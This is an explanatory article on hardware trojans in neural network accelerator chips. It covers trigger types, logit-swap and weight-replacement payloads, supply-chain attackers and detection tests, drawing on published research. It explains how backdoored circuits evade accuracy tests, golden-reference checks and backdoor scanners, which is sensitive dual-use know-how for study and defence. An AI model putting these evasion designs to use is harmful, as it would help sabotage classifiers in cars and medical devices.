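# Bit, Combinational and Sequential Triggers in Hardware Trojans Against Neural Network Circuits

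## Neural network chips and the hardware trojan

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit that stays inactive until some chosen condition holds. The trigger detects that condition, and the payload does the harm. Chips that run neural networks are one possible target. Such a chip might classify images in a car or a diagnostic instrument, and the payload can be as small as a change to one or two numbers at the end of a long calculation.

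Engineers had studied trojans in other chips for years before anyone applied the idea to neural networks in 2018. In May of that year, *Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018) paired a trojan circuit with a network whose weights were set so that it gives wrong answers once the circuit switches some of them off. A month later, *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) altered the circuitry of a few neurons without changing the weights, and presented this as the first hardware trojan attack on a neural network.

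### Gates and flip-flops

A digital chip works with bits, each carried by a wire whose voltage counts as 0 or 1. A gate is a small group of transistors that computes one output bit from its input bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A multiplexer is an electronic switch made from a few gates. It has two data inputs $a$ and $b$ and a select input $s$, and its output equals $a$ when $s=0$ and $b$ when $s=1$.

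Apart from a tiny delay, a logic gate's output depends only on its present inputs. Engineers call a circuit like this combinational logic. An example is a comparator that outputs 1 when an eight-bit number equals 200 and 0 otherwise.

A flip-flop stores one bit. At each tick of the chip's clock it copies the bit at its input and holds that value until the next tick. Flip-flops and gates together make sequential logic, whose output depends on past inputs as well as current ones. A counter is a simple example. Its flip-flops hold a number, and its gates compute that number plus one for the next tick. A finite-state machine is more general. Its flip-flops hold the current state, and its gates compute the next state from the current state and the inputs.

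A tester can learn how a combinational circuit responds to an input by applying it once. A sequential circuit with $k$ flip-flops can have up to $2^k$ states, and the same input can produce different outputs in different states, so a correct output in one test doesn't guarantee a correct output for the same input later.

### One image through an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip, or a block within one, that runs neural networks fast. Some accelerators are ASICs, chips with a fixed circuit. Others run on an FPGA, a chip whose logic and wiring the user configures by loading a file called a bitstream. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) uses FPGA accelerators from FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into a hardware design. One of these accelerators serves as the example here.

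The image is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten classes such as cat, horse and ship. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 3,072 numbers. A memory controller fetches them from the board's memory and streams them into the first layer. Each neuron there multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Clements and Lao write the step for a whole layer as

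$$H_l = f_l(W_l \cdot H_{l-1}),$$

where $H_{l-1}$ holds the activations of the layer before, $W_l$ the weights and $f_l$ the simple function.

In this network the first layer produces 64 grids of 30 by 30 activations. Each of these 57,600 numbers is the sum of 27 products, from a window of three by three pixels in three colours, so the first layer alone takes about 1.6 million multiplications. Large banks of multipliers and adders do this work, and Li and colleagues describe two ways to arrange them. An adder tree sums many products at once. A multiply-accumulate unit adds the products one at a time to a running total, and its normal design includes flip-flops to store that total.

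Later layers reduce the data to 256 numbers, expand it to 512, and end with ten logits, the raw scores of the ten classes. A last block compares the logits and outputs the position of the largest, which is the chip's answer for that inference (one run of the network on one input). FINN gives every layer its own hardware, whereas other accelerators reuse one array of units for each layer in turn. In both designs, the answer depends only on which logit is largest, so a circuit that can alter the logits controls the answer without changing any of the millions of operations before them.

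### Trigger and payload in a small example

In CIFAR-10, counting from zero, class 3 is cat and class 7 is horse. Let $z_3$ and $z_7$ be the logits that the network computes for them, and let $t$ be a single bit, the output of a trigger. Two multiplexers, each as wide as a logit, sit between the last layer and the block that picks the largest score:

$$z_3' = \begin{cases} z_3 & t=0\\ z_7 & t=1\end{cases} \qquad z_7' = \begin{cases} z_7 & t=0\\ z_3 & t=1\end{cases}$$

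When $t=0$, both scores pass through unchanged and the chip's answers match those of a clean chip. If $t=1$ and the camera captures a cat, with a score of 41 for cat and 12 for horse, the multiplexers swap the two scores and the chip classifies the image as a horse. The chip still classifies a ship correctly, because a ship's cat and horse scores are both low. Ahmed and colleagues give swapping classes 3 and 7 as an example. They ran logit swaps on a real FPGA board, along with payloads that raise or lower one logit by a constant.

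The example does not specify the source of $t$. It could be a wire to an extra pin, the output of gates that detect particular data, or the output of a counter. The two multiplexers would be the same in each case, so an inspector who finds them on the path of the logits, where the specification has plain wires, has found the trojan without needing to know what drives $t$.

Clements and Lao forced a chosen input into a chosen class by changing only the circuitry, which shows that hardware alone can do more than Li and colleagues thought. Li and colleagues believed it could do little more than swap two logits or crash the system, so they combined changes to the circuit and the weights.

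### Who could insert a trojan

A chip design changes form several times before manufacture. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, describes the steps. Designers write source code that describes the registers (rows of flip-flops) and the logic between them. A synthesis tool translates the code into a netlist, a list of the circuit's gates and their connections. Placement and routing tools turn the netlist into a layout, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire and from which a foundry manufactures the chip. Few companies do all of this themselves, and each outside party handles the design in a different form.

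| Position | What it handles | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a bought-in design block | Source code, netlist or layout of its own block | The rest of the chip, and the customer's weights |
| Maker of a design tool, or a rogue employee | The design as it passes through the tool or the team | The trained network and its data |
| External design house | Source code or netlist of the chip, the layout, and the test circuitry it adds | Training and test data |
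| Foundry | The complete layout, in all its layers | The source code, and any account of what each part does |

A party with incomplete knowledge of the network can still be a plausible attacker. Ahmed and colleagues assumed an attacker inside the FINN compiler who has neither the user's training data nor the trained model. This attacker can still swap logits, because the compiler determines where the ten scores leave the last layer. Tehranipoor's (2021) University of Florida lecture slides, *Hardware Trojan*, reproduce a published account in which a foundry can cause random failures immediately but must reverse-engineer the layout before it can cause a chosen malfunction. If the designer has wired the weights permanently into the chip to save time and power, as Clements and Lao consider plausible, the layout also reveals the weights.

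The same account classes the block supplier, chip developer and foundry each as trustworthy or not, which gives seven combinations with at least one bad actor, four of them with two or three. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a 2025 white paper from the US standards institute NIST, considers cooperation between parties at different stages and proposes a metric for the severity of such threats.

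Which comparison can detect a trojan depends on where in the supply chain it was inserted. If the foundry added it, comparing the chip with the customer's design files can expose it, because the files don't contain it. A trojan from a block supplier or a compromised tool is already in the files when they reach the foundry. Every chip made from those files will contain it, so comparing a chip with the files or with others from the same batch won't reveal it.

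### Model backdoors and run-time faults

A wrong answer from a neural network chip can have malicious causes other than a trojan. The most familiar is a model backdoor, hidden behaviour stored in the network's weights, with no change to the chip. An attacker creates one by slipping doctored examples into the training data or by editing the weights directly. The network then responds to a trigger pattern, a mark such as a small red square in a corner of the image. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, write the marked image as

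$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\delta,$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ the pattern, and $m$ a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The backdoored network puts $x'$ in the attacker's class and goes on classifying $x$ correctly.

An attacker can also disturb a chip whose circuitry and weights are both sound. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, rapid repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows, which may hold weights. Amgain and colleagues point out that such physical attacks are unreliable and need access to the system while it runs. Inserting a trojan requires access during design or manufacture, and the altered circuit then behaves the same way every time its trigger condition is met.

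Running the same weights on a trusted chip helps to tell the cases apart. If the wrong answers appear there too, the weights are the cause. If they appear only on the original chip, even after a fresh copy of the weights is loaded, the hardware is the likely cause, because reloading corrects any flipped bits in memory. The test works only if someone has noticed the wrong answers and can reproduce them, and its results are harder to interpret when an attack uses both the weights and the hardware. In HAMLOCK, the weights respond to the trigger pattern only by producing a distinctive activation, and a circuit then causes the wrong answer. On a trusted chip, the same weights therefore classify even the marked images correctly.

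### How manufacturers test chips

Factory tests look for manufacturing defects, such as a broken wire or a gate whose output is stuck at 0. Engineers derive the test inputs from the netlist so that each plausible defect in the intended gates would change some output. They also add scan chains, extra wiring that connects the flip-flops and lets a tester load and read values inside the chip. These tests can cover the designed circuit very well and still miss a trojan, because gates added by a foundry are not in the netlist. Tehranipoor says a main reason conventional testing fails is that it does not target additional functions.

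The alternative is to test behaviour by applying inputs and checking outputs. Testing every input is infeasible even for small circuits. Tehranipoor's example is an adder with 64 input bits and a carry bit, which has $2^{65}$ possible inputs. He rounds this down to $10^{18}$ and obtains 317 years at 100 million tests a second; the unrounded figure gives nearly 12,000 years. A CIFAR-10 image has far more possible values than the adder has inputs, since it contains 24,576 bits at eight bits per colour value.

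Checking an output also requires knowing the correct one. Engineers compare a chip or design with a golden reference, which is one they trust to be clean. Many physical methods for finding trojans, such as measuring power consumption, need a golden chip, but buyers of a design block often have only a specification. A comparison also covers only the inputs and states that someone tries. FINN compares its generated hardware with a golden reference in simulation, but Ahmed and colleagues found that it uses a single input and resets the circuit before each check, so their trojan, which has memory, passed.

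Buyers of a neural network chip are likely to run a further test of their own. They feed it held-out images, pictures with known labels that played no part in training, and count the correct answers. That measures how well the network does on ordinary pictures, and a trigger's designer picks a condition that ordinary pictures do not meet. Let $p$ be the firing probability, the chance that one ordinary test input satisfies the trigger's condition. If the $N$ test images are independent, and earlier inputs have no bearing on whether the trigger fires, the chance that it never fires during the test is

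$$(1-p)^N.$$

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If the trigger has a one-in-a-million chance of firing on each image ($p = 10^{-6}$), there is a 99% chance that it never fires during the full test. If it does fire, it will usually spoil one answer, which changes the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. A tester would need about $3/p$ images, here three million, for a 95% chance that the trigger fires at least once. If the trigger is on a separate pin that nobody drives during the test, $p$ is zero and no number of images will fire it. Clements and Lao made it a design requirement that the trojan change no predictions on test data the attacker has never seen. In *Hu-Fu*, the tampered network scored 91.78% on CIFAR-10 with its trigger off, against 91.79% for the original.

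### Reported cases

There is little public evidence of hardware trojans outside the laboratory. Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that hardware trojans, in chips of any kind, "have not been reported in the wild". For neural network chips in particular, Amgain and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" while arguing that their own attack is practical. They cite documented silicon backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and in secure-boot modules, which check a device's software when it starts. Those cases are relevant to whether hidden functions can reach finished products, but they do not involve accelerators, and a backdoor is not necessarily the work of a saboteur in the supply chain.

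The remaining evidence concerns what attackers could do. The trade publication EEJournal reported that researchers at Tallinn University of Technology had demonstrated a way to add a trojan to the mask sets a foundry uses to print a chip. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists trojans in GPUs and TPUs, the processors that run large AI systems, among the risks of outsourced hardware. Amgain and colleagues exclude commercial GPUs from their threat model and focus on custom chips for small devices, whose makers depend more on outside designers and manufacturers.

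It is hard to say how much the lack of reported cases proves. A trojan that fires once, after months of service, would look like a random hardware glitch, as Amgain and colleagues note, and its victim might never investigate. We should therefore expect under-reporting, but the same reasoning would apply if no trojans existed. For now, the case for taking trojans in accelerators seriously rests on working demonstrations that researchers built themselves and tested in simulation or on development boards.

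## What separates the three kinds of trigger

In the cat-and-horse example, the source of the bit $t$ determines who can set off the trojan and what a tester would have to do to see it act. A bit trigger takes $t$ from a single wire that carries none of the chip's data. A combinational trigger computes $t$ from the signals present at one moment. A sequential trigger computes $t$ from those signals and stored state.

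### Formal definitions

Let $T_i$ be the trigger's output in clock cycle $i$, with $T_i = 1$ when the payload should act. Let $s_i$ be a bit set from outside, $x_i$ the signals that the trigger reads inside the chip, and $m_i$ the contents of the trigger's own memory. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bit:}\quad & T_i = s_i\\
\text{combinational:}\quad & T_i = f(x_i)\\
\text{sequential:}\quad & T_i = g(m_i, x_i), \qquad m_{i+1} = h(m_i, x_i)
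\end{aligned}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are fixed functions that output 0 or 1, and $h$ updates the memory after each cycle. A trigger is sequential only if its memory can change its output, meaning that two input histories ending in the same $x_i$ give different outputs, so a comparator with an idle flip-flop beside it is combinational.

Jain, Zhou and Guin explain in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* that the simplest combinational trigger is an AND gate. The Trojan's designer usually connects it to signals that rarely change value. If the gate is connected to six independent signals, each equal to 1 for one in ten circuit inputs, it outputs 1 for one circuit input in a million.

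Haider, Jin and van Dijk (2016), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design*, distinguish the trigger condition, an event in the circuit, from the trigger signal, the wire or wires that activate the payload when that event occurs. Their example is a half adder, which adds two bits $A$ and $B$ and should output the sum bit $S = 1$ only when they differ. The trojan's trigger condition is $A = B$, and its payload then outputs $S = B$. When $A = B = 1$, the output is 1 instead of 0. When $A = B = 0$, the trigger also fires, but the output is 0, which is correct. Haider and colleagues call this implicit malicious behaviour, because someone who watches only the output cannot tell that the trojan has acted.

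The three classes make different demands on an attacker and on a tester:

| | Bit trigger | Combinational trigger | Sequential trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act to fire it | Someone who can set the wire | Someone who supplies the chosen data, unless it turns up by chance | Someone who supplies the series in order; nobody, if it counts clock cycles |
| Access needed | The pin, or a component connected to it | One input to the chip, for instance what its camera sees | Repeated inputs over time; none for a clock count |
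| Circuitry added | A wire, and perhaps a pin | Gates, more of them for a narrower condition | Gates and flip-flops |
| What a tester must do | Drive every pin, including undocumented ones, to both values | Find one input that meets the condition | Apply the right series without a reset, or run the chip long enough |

### Where the division comes from

The split between combinational and sequential triggers is older than trojans in neural network chips. Haider and colleagues report a taxonomy by Bhunia and colleagues that divides triggers into digital and analog. It divides the digital ones further into combinational triggers, which are comparators, and sequential triggers, which also have memory.

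In *Hu-Fu*, Li and colleagues list combinational, sequential, voltage and sensor triggers as examples. They say that the simplest trigger is a one-bit wire connected to a pin, and that more complicated triggers are usually better hidden but use more of the chip. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) repeats the four types in its summary of *Hu-Fu*. It describes the triggers as arrangements of multiplexers, but the multiplexers in *Hu-Fu* are part of the payload. Because the survey takes its list from *Hu-Fu*, the agreement between the two papers is not evidence that the field has settled on four types.

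"Bit trigger" is not a standard name, and Li and colleagues describe the wire without giving it a class of its own. Logically, the wire is a combinational trigger if $x$ may include the signal on a pin, since $T = s$ then has the form $f(x) = x$. A separate class is useful in practice because test images, which can set the signals inside an accelerator, cannot set a wire that is independent of the data.

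General taxonomies often divide triggers by external and internal activation, which does not match the division into bit, combinational and sequential triggers. Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy*, a set of slides from a public collection of trojan test circuits, classes a trigger as external if it tracks user inputs or the outputs of other components, and as internal if it responds to elapsed time or a physical condition such as temperature. Under this scheme, a hidden pin and a comparator that recognises an image are both external. A sequential trigger is external if it responds to a series of images and internal if it counts clock cycles. Other classifications place combinational and sequential triggers under internal activation because the circuitry that detects the condition is inside the chip, so the meaning of "external" depends on the classification.

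### Clock cycles and inferences

The definitions above count time in clock cycles, but an accelerator needs many cycles to read one image. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2024) uses traffic-sign images of 200 by 200 pixels in three colours. Its accelerator receives 16 bytes at a time, so at one byte per colour value an image takes at least 7,500 transfers.

Suppose a trigger responds to a red square in the corner of the image. The square's pixels arrive in different cycles, so the trigger needs flip-flops to record that the first row matched while it receives the next. By the cycle definition it is sequential. If those flip-flops clear before the next image, however, the result for each image depends on that image alone. Let $X_n$ be all the data of inference $n$, and $M_n$ whatever the trigger has kept from earlier inferences. Counted in inferences, the definitions become

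$$T_n = F(X_n) \quad\text{(combinational)}, \qquad T_n = G(M_n, X_n) \quad\text{(sequential)},$$

and the red-square trigger is combinational. A trojan by Zhao and colleagues, which Jin and colleagues summarise, is a published example of the same ambiguity. It counts similarities in the traffic between accelerator and memory until they pass a threshold, so it needs memory at gate level, yet a special pattern in the picture produces the similarities.

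Conversely, a combinational trigger can depend on values from many steps. A first-layer neuron in the FINN accelerator adds up 27 products, which would take a multiply-accumulate unit 27 steps. A comparator that reads the final total has no memory of its own, but its output depends on everything the unit added in those steps. It counts as combinational because the memory belongs to the accelerator, which would need it even without the Trojan. Memory in the payload doesn't change the trigger's class either. One of Li and colleagues' payloads contains a finite-state machine that counts channels, and a plain wire can still trigger it.

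Cycles are the natural unit for an engineer who inspects a netlist for gates and flip-flops, but inferences are more useful to a buyer who tests the chip with pictures. The estimate $(1-p)^N$ for the chance that a trigger does not fire during $N$ test images holds for the red-square trigger, whatever the order of the images. It fails when the trigger depends on $M_n$. A buyer who resets the chip before every image could still find the red-square trigger by luck, but would never fire one that needs two particular images in a row.

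### A pin that sets a latch

A latch is a circuit that stores one bit. Suppose the hidden pin drives a latch, which in turn drives the payload:

$$T_i = m_i, \qquad m_{i+1} = m_i \lor s_i,$$

where $\lor$ means "or". One pulse on the pin sets $m$ to 1, and it stays there until a reset or a loss of power. The formula is that of a sequential trigger, although no data from the accelerator appears in it. Jain and colleagues describe a relative of this circuit, in which a single event starts a counter that then advances with every clock cycle.

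With a latch, the attacker only has to set the pin to 1 for a moment, rather than hold it there for as long as the wrong answers should continue, as a plain wire requires. An investigator who later finds the pin at 0 might therefore wrongly rule it out as the trigger. Otherwise the circuit behaves like a bit trigger. Test images alone never fire it, but a tester who pulses the pin and then runs suitable images will see the effect. It is most useful to describe the circuit as a bit trigger followed by one bit of memory, because an inspector can also find the extra storage element.

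### A trojan loaded after deployment

The maker of a general-purpose accelerator rarely knows which network a customer will run on it, so a trojan that alters particular weights cannot have its targets built in. Warnecke and colleagues designed one that stays empty until the chip is in use. An attacker then obtains the network from a device, works out a small set of changed weights and loads them into the trojan. They suggest that in a car this could happen during a routine inspection or through remote access.

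The trojan was added to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and run on an FPGA board with a network that recognises traffic signs. Once loaded, the trojan replaces 30 weights whenever that network runs. The network then classifies a stop sign with a patch covering 6.25% of the image as a right-of-way sign in 78.15% of cases. Accuracy on clean images stays at about 94%, the same as for the unaltered network on that hardware. The trojan increases the size of the circuit by 0.24% and does not slow inference.

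The chip misreads a sign only when the attacker has loaded the changed weights, the target network is running, and the patch is in the picture. The trojan's gates check only for the target network. As weights arrive, the gates compare each load's memory address with a stored list. A shift register, a row of flip-flops whose bits move one place with every transfer, then selects the lines of data to replace. The circuit is sequential at the level of clock cycles, but it is hardly a trigger at the level of inferences because it fires every time the target network runs, whatever the image shows. The changed weights respond to the patch, as they would in a model backdoor, but the copy of the network outside the chip remains clean.

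The three classes fit this case badly. "Sequential" correctly describes how the circuit finds the weights, but it suggests that somebody must supply a series of inputs, when a person can cause the wrong answer just by putting a patch on a sign. The case also shows that a trojan can stay silent without a low firing probability. After loading, the hardware trigger fires on every test image but the answers still look normal, so the malicious behaviour is implicit across the whole test set.

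Warnecke and colleagues see few ways to detect the trojan. Comparing many of the chip's outputs with those of the same network run in software could reveal discrepancies, though it would not identify the patch. Sending the weights to the chip in a different order would stop the trojan from finding the right ones, but would not reveal its presence.

The experiment loaded the changed weights by updating the FPGA's bitstream, which also defines the circuit. A chip with a fixed circuit would need a separate way to load them. None was built, so this part of the attack is supported by argument rather than by experiment.

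### A wrong key in a locked chip

Some designers protect a chip against a dishonest foundry with logic locking. They add gates that make part of the circuit depend on a secret key, which they withhold from the foundry. With the wrong key, the locked part gives wrong outputs for a fixed set of inputs. Many schemes keep that set very small, because errors on many inputs would help an attacker work out the correct key. In two well-known schemes, the set is $1/2^k$ of all inputs for a key of $k$ bits.

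Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, asked whether a foundry could choose a wrong key whose errors fall on one class of image. Their foundry makes extra chips, sets the chosen key and sells them on the grey market. Let $a$ be the activation of a locked neuron. The chip passes on

$$y = g(a; k),$$

where $g(a;k) = a$ if the key $k$ is correct. For a wrong key, $y$ is far off for a narrow range of $a$, and the key determines where that range lies. The foundry looks for a key that puts the range where the neuron responds to the target class.

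The experiments were simulated in PyTorch, a neural network library, with one locked neuron in each of three networks. In the largest, which classifies CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell by an average of 74 percentage points on the chosen class and 1.7 points on the other classes. The smallest network, trained on handwritten digits, lost about 40 points on the chosen class, and in one run it lost 22 points on another digit. In a separate experiment on the middle-sized network, steering the errors towards a class of the attacker's choice raised the share of images assigned to that class by only 1.15 points on average. Xu and colleagues explain that the key controls when the error occurs but not how large it is.

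Once the key is in place, the error depends only on the present activation, so the condition has the form $T = f(x)$ and is combinational. However, nobody has added a trojan. Haider and colleagues define a trojan as extra circuitry that the design does not need to meet its specification, and they call a loophole that needs no extra circuitry an exploit. The designer added the locking gates, and only the value of the key is wrong, so comparing the chip with its design files would not reveal the fault.

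An ordinary accuracy test would detect this attack more easily than one with a rare trigger. The chosen class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so the reported losses lower overall accuracy by about nine percentage points, which a buyer who knew the network's normal score would notice. Xu and colleagues concede that the attack has limited stealth and leave triggers that affect only a few images of a class to future work.

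### Voltage, temperature and stored charge

Two of Li and colleagues' four types, voltage and sensor triggers, do not clearly fit any of the three classes. A sensor trigger might fire when the chip exceeds a certain temperature. Like a bit trigger, it is independent of the data and could be written as $T = s$, where $s$ is the output of a sensor. But it has no pin, and it may not need an attacker present, since a hot day could be enough to fire it. A tester would have to vary the chip's surroundings as well as its inputs.

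Triggers that store charge come closer to a standard class. Jain and colleagues describe one by Yang and colleagues, known as A2, which uses a capacitor, a component that holds electric charge. Each time a nearby wire switches, a little charge flows onto the capacitor, and between switches some of it leaks away. The trigger fires when the voltage passes a threshold. A simple model is

$$v_{i+1} = \lambda v_i + c_i, \qquad T_i = 1 \text{ if } v_i > \theta,$$

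where $v_i$ is the voltage, $c_i$ equals 1 if the wire switched in cycle $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the voltage that survives a cycle. Take $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\theta = 6$ as illustrative values. If the wire switches in every cycle, the voltage passes the threshold after nine switches. If it switches in every fifth cycle, the voltage never gets above 2.5, however long the chip runs.

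Jain and colleagues note that such a trojan can be modelled as a kind of sequential one, and the formula fits this description, with $v$ in the role of the memory $m$. The resemblance is weaker in the physical chip, where the trojan has no flip-flop for an inspector to find and its memory fades with time. A flip-flop keeps its bit whether the chip runs fast or slowly, but this trojan's charge has longer to leak when a tester runs the chip slowly, so a series of inputs that fires the trigger at full speed may fail to fire it at a lower speed.

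An ordinary logic simulation represents every wire as 0 or 1, so it also leaves out temperature and leaking charge. Simulating the netlist can fire a digital trigger if someone finds the right inputs, but no input will fire a trigger whose condition the simulator does not model.

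## The bit trigger, a hidden extra pin

A bit trigger is a wire that someone sets to 1 to change how the accelerator behaves. The change lasts until the wire returns to 0, and the trigger does not have to recognise or count anything. *Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective* (Xu, Arafin and Qu, 2021) cites a single example, *Hu-Fu*.

### Two behaviours in one set of weights

*Hu-Fu* relies on the fact that engineers can delete many of a trained neural network's weights without losing much accuracy. A fraction of the weights can therefore perform the network's task, or a different one. Li and colleagues trained such a fraction to give the attacker's answers. They then kept those weights fixed and trained the rest until the complete network gave correct answers.

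The wire determines whether the remaining weights count. Let $A$ be the attacker's subset, $R$ the remaining weights and $s$ the bit on the wire. A neuron's sum is then

$$a = \sum_{i\in A} w_i x_i + (1-s)\sum_{i\in R} w_i x_i.$$

Suppose the products from $A$ add up to −3 and those from $R$ to 8. With $s=0$, the neuron passes on their sum, 5. With $s=1$, the adders count the products from $R$ as zero, so the sum is −3, and a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero passes on 0. The same thing happens throughout the network, and by the last layer the differences can change the class the network assigns to an image.

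The chip's layout limits which weights can form the subset, because the wire must drop the same positions in every calculation. Li and colleagues tried two layouts. In one, the chip processes a three-by-three window of weights at once, and the subset is the cross at the centre of each window. In the other, it processes eight input channels (grids of numbers that a layer receives) at once, and the subset is the weights for two of the eight. A larger subset makes the attack more effective but leaves fewer weights to restore normal accuracy.

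### What Li and colleagues measured

The experiments ran ResNet20, a standard image classifier, in the TensorFlow software library, not on a chip. They measured the network's outputs with and without the remaining weights. In the swap tests, the attacker's subset of weights makes the network swap two classes. In the stranger test, the subset makes the network identify a person missing from the normal training data as someone it was trained to recognize.

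| Test | Subset | Original accuracy | Accuracy with wire at 0 | Attack success with wire at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, swap | Cross | 91.79% | 91.78% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, swap | Channels | 91.79% | 91.61% | 70.4% |
| YouTube Faces, swap | Cross | 99.40% | 99.51% | 100% |
| YouTube Faces, swap | Channels | 99.40% | 99.38% | 100% |
| YouTube Faces, stranger | Cross | 99.40% | 99.37% | 78.9% |
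| YouTube Faces, stranger | Channels | 99.40% | 99.48% | 70% |

On CIFAR-10, the swapped classes were aeroplane and automobile. The difference between 91.79% and 91.78% is one of the 10,000 test images, so an accuracy test with the wire at 0 cannot expose the cross-shaped subset. With the wire at 1, the network classified 95.2% of aeroplanes as automobiles and 90.1% of automobiles as aeroplanes. The channel subset did worse mainly on aeroplanes, with 56.9% classified as automobiles and about 40% as other classes. Li and colleagues explain that removing whole channels damages a network more than removing single weights.

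The 100% result on faces is weaker evidence than it looks, because a swap of two people involves about 20 test pictures, and these are probably very similar to frames the network had trained on. Li and colleagues took 100 frames for each of 1,283 people from the YouTube Faces videos and kept a tenth of all frames for testing, or about ten per person.

For the stranger test, Li and colleagues removed the politician Andrés Manuel López Obrador from the normal training set and gave the attacker's subset ten pictures of him labelled as another man, Frank Beamer. With the cross-shaped subset and the wire at 1, the network identified him as Beamer in 78.9% of test pictures, with a confidence of 0.92. With the wire at 0, it still did so in 12.2% of them, or 44.4% with the channel subset. These percentages are consistent with a test on his other 90 pictures. The hidden behaviour therefore sometimes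 appears during normal operation, although a buyer would notice only by showing the system pictures of this man. They give no figure for how often a clean network makes the same mistake.

They also proposed a subset that makes the product slightly less accurate when someone sets the wire, but reported no results for it. Using "a simple simulation", they estimated that the trojan adds almost no circuitry on an FPGA, because it can reuse a reset signal that the adders already have. They tested no detection methods, leaving that to future work. Ahmed and colleagues ran a trojan on an FPGA board, but it used counters as its trigger, so their experiment did not test the hidden pin.

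### Who can reach the wire

The main advantage of a bit trigger is that it arrives on a wire, so nobody has to alter the input. Li and colleagues argue that trigger patterns in the input tend to give an attacker away. A face recognition system triggered by reading glasses would misidentify so many people that its users would become suspicious, and a guard would be likely to stop anyone wearing clown glasses.

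Many tools for finding model backdoors cannot find this trigger because ordinary data cannot activate it. Xu, Arafin and Qu note that these tools look for the smallest input, or the smallest change to an input, that causes a wrong answer, and that this is not useful against hardware trojans.

The drawback is access. *Hu-Fu* assumes that the attackers supply the accelerator and its software tools and can act only before the customer deploys the network. Yet somebody has to set the wire afterwards, and Li and colleagues do not explain who would. Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby (2011), in *Hardware Trojans*, a review for Australia's defence science organisation, list some general possibilities:

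- a button or switch attached to the device, which needs a person on the spot;
- another component connected to the chip, such as a memory device, which the attacker must also control;
- a receiver or antenna built into the chip, which works at a distance but takes far more circuitry than a wire.

Anyone who can open a door camera and touch a pin could also tamper with the camera or the lock. A hidden pin is therefore most useful to an attacker who has very brief access or already controls a neighbouring component. The second case is plausible when one company supplies both the accelerator and its board.

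Hidden communication through a port has a precedent in encryption hardware. In *Experiences in Hardware Trojan design and implementation* (2009), Jin, Kupp and Makris describe trojans they built for a 2008 competition at the Polytechnic Institute of New York University. The organisers gave each team the source code of an FPGA-based encryption device and a month to compromise it. Beaumont and colleagues report that one of the trojans from Jin's team communicated through an otherwise unused external port. Across all the entries, 75% of the trojans were in the input and output circuitry. This gives an inspector good reason to start with the ports, although student entries are a poor guide to real saboteurs.

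### Comparing ports, pads and pins

An outside signal enters the netlist through a port, a named connection at the design's edge. On the silicon, the port becomes a pad, a small metal contact that the package connects to an external pin. An inspector lists the ports, pads and pins separately and checks each list against the specification. If the specification names 84 signals and the netlist has 85 ports, someone has to explain the extra port.

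All the lists matter because a pad a foundry adds is not in the netlist, so an inspector must look for it on the finished chip, for instance with chip imaging. A pad that isn't connected to a pin is of little use to an attacker in the field, who would have to open the package to touch it.

Unexplained connections are also common in chips without Trojans. Manufacturers add pads for tests before packaging, and a standard package may have more pins than the chip needs. The data sheet marks the spare pins "no connection", and an electrical measurement can show whether they are unconnected. Finished products also often keep working debug connections. DatanoiseTV, in a guide to examining circuit boards, calls these the most common finding and mentions unlabelled contacts and contacts hidden under a sticker. The comparison therefore gives the inspector a list of connections to investigate, most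 of which are probably harmless.

### Tracing what each input can affect

With the netlist, an inspector can trace each input through every gate it reaches. An input described as controlling a status light should not reach the adders. In *Hu-Fu*, the trigger wire has to reach every adder that drops products, so it is hard to overlook once someone traces it. In the cat-and-horse example, the wire would reach only two multiplexers, which are easier to miss.

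Reach alone does not settle the matter, because clock and reset signals legitimately reach almost everything, and *Hu-Fu*'s trojan reuses the reset. The inspector also has to check what the input does. Let $C(x,s)$ be the chip's scores for image $x$ when the suspect pin has the value $s$. A pin that should not affect the scores must satisfy

$$C(x,0) = C(x,1)\quad\text{for every image } x,$$

and a single image that breaks the equality is enough to show that it does affect them.

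Automated screening can miss this kind of wire. FANCI, a method described in Tech Design Forums' *Hardware trojan attacks and countermeasures*, flags wires that almost never determine an output, but the wire in *Hu-Fu* changes the sums for nearly every image.

### Driving the pin to both values

A tester can do the same check on a finished chip without a netlist. The tester records the chip's scores on a set of known images, then runs the images again with an undocumented pin set to 0 and once more with it set to 1. A single wire has only two states, so a tester who knows about it has only two settings to try, fewer than for any other trigger.

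Even so, detection depends on what the tester measures. In the CIFAR-10 swap with the cross-shaped subset, a random test picture has about an 18.5% chance of revealing the swap when the pin is at 1, since two of the ten classes are affected. Twenty pictures have about a 98% chance. The change in the stranger test is harder to detect, because the network still identified known people with 99.17% accuracy with the pin at 1, against 99.37% with it at 0. A tester who counts correct answers on a few hundred pictures of known people could set the right pin and see nothing unusual.

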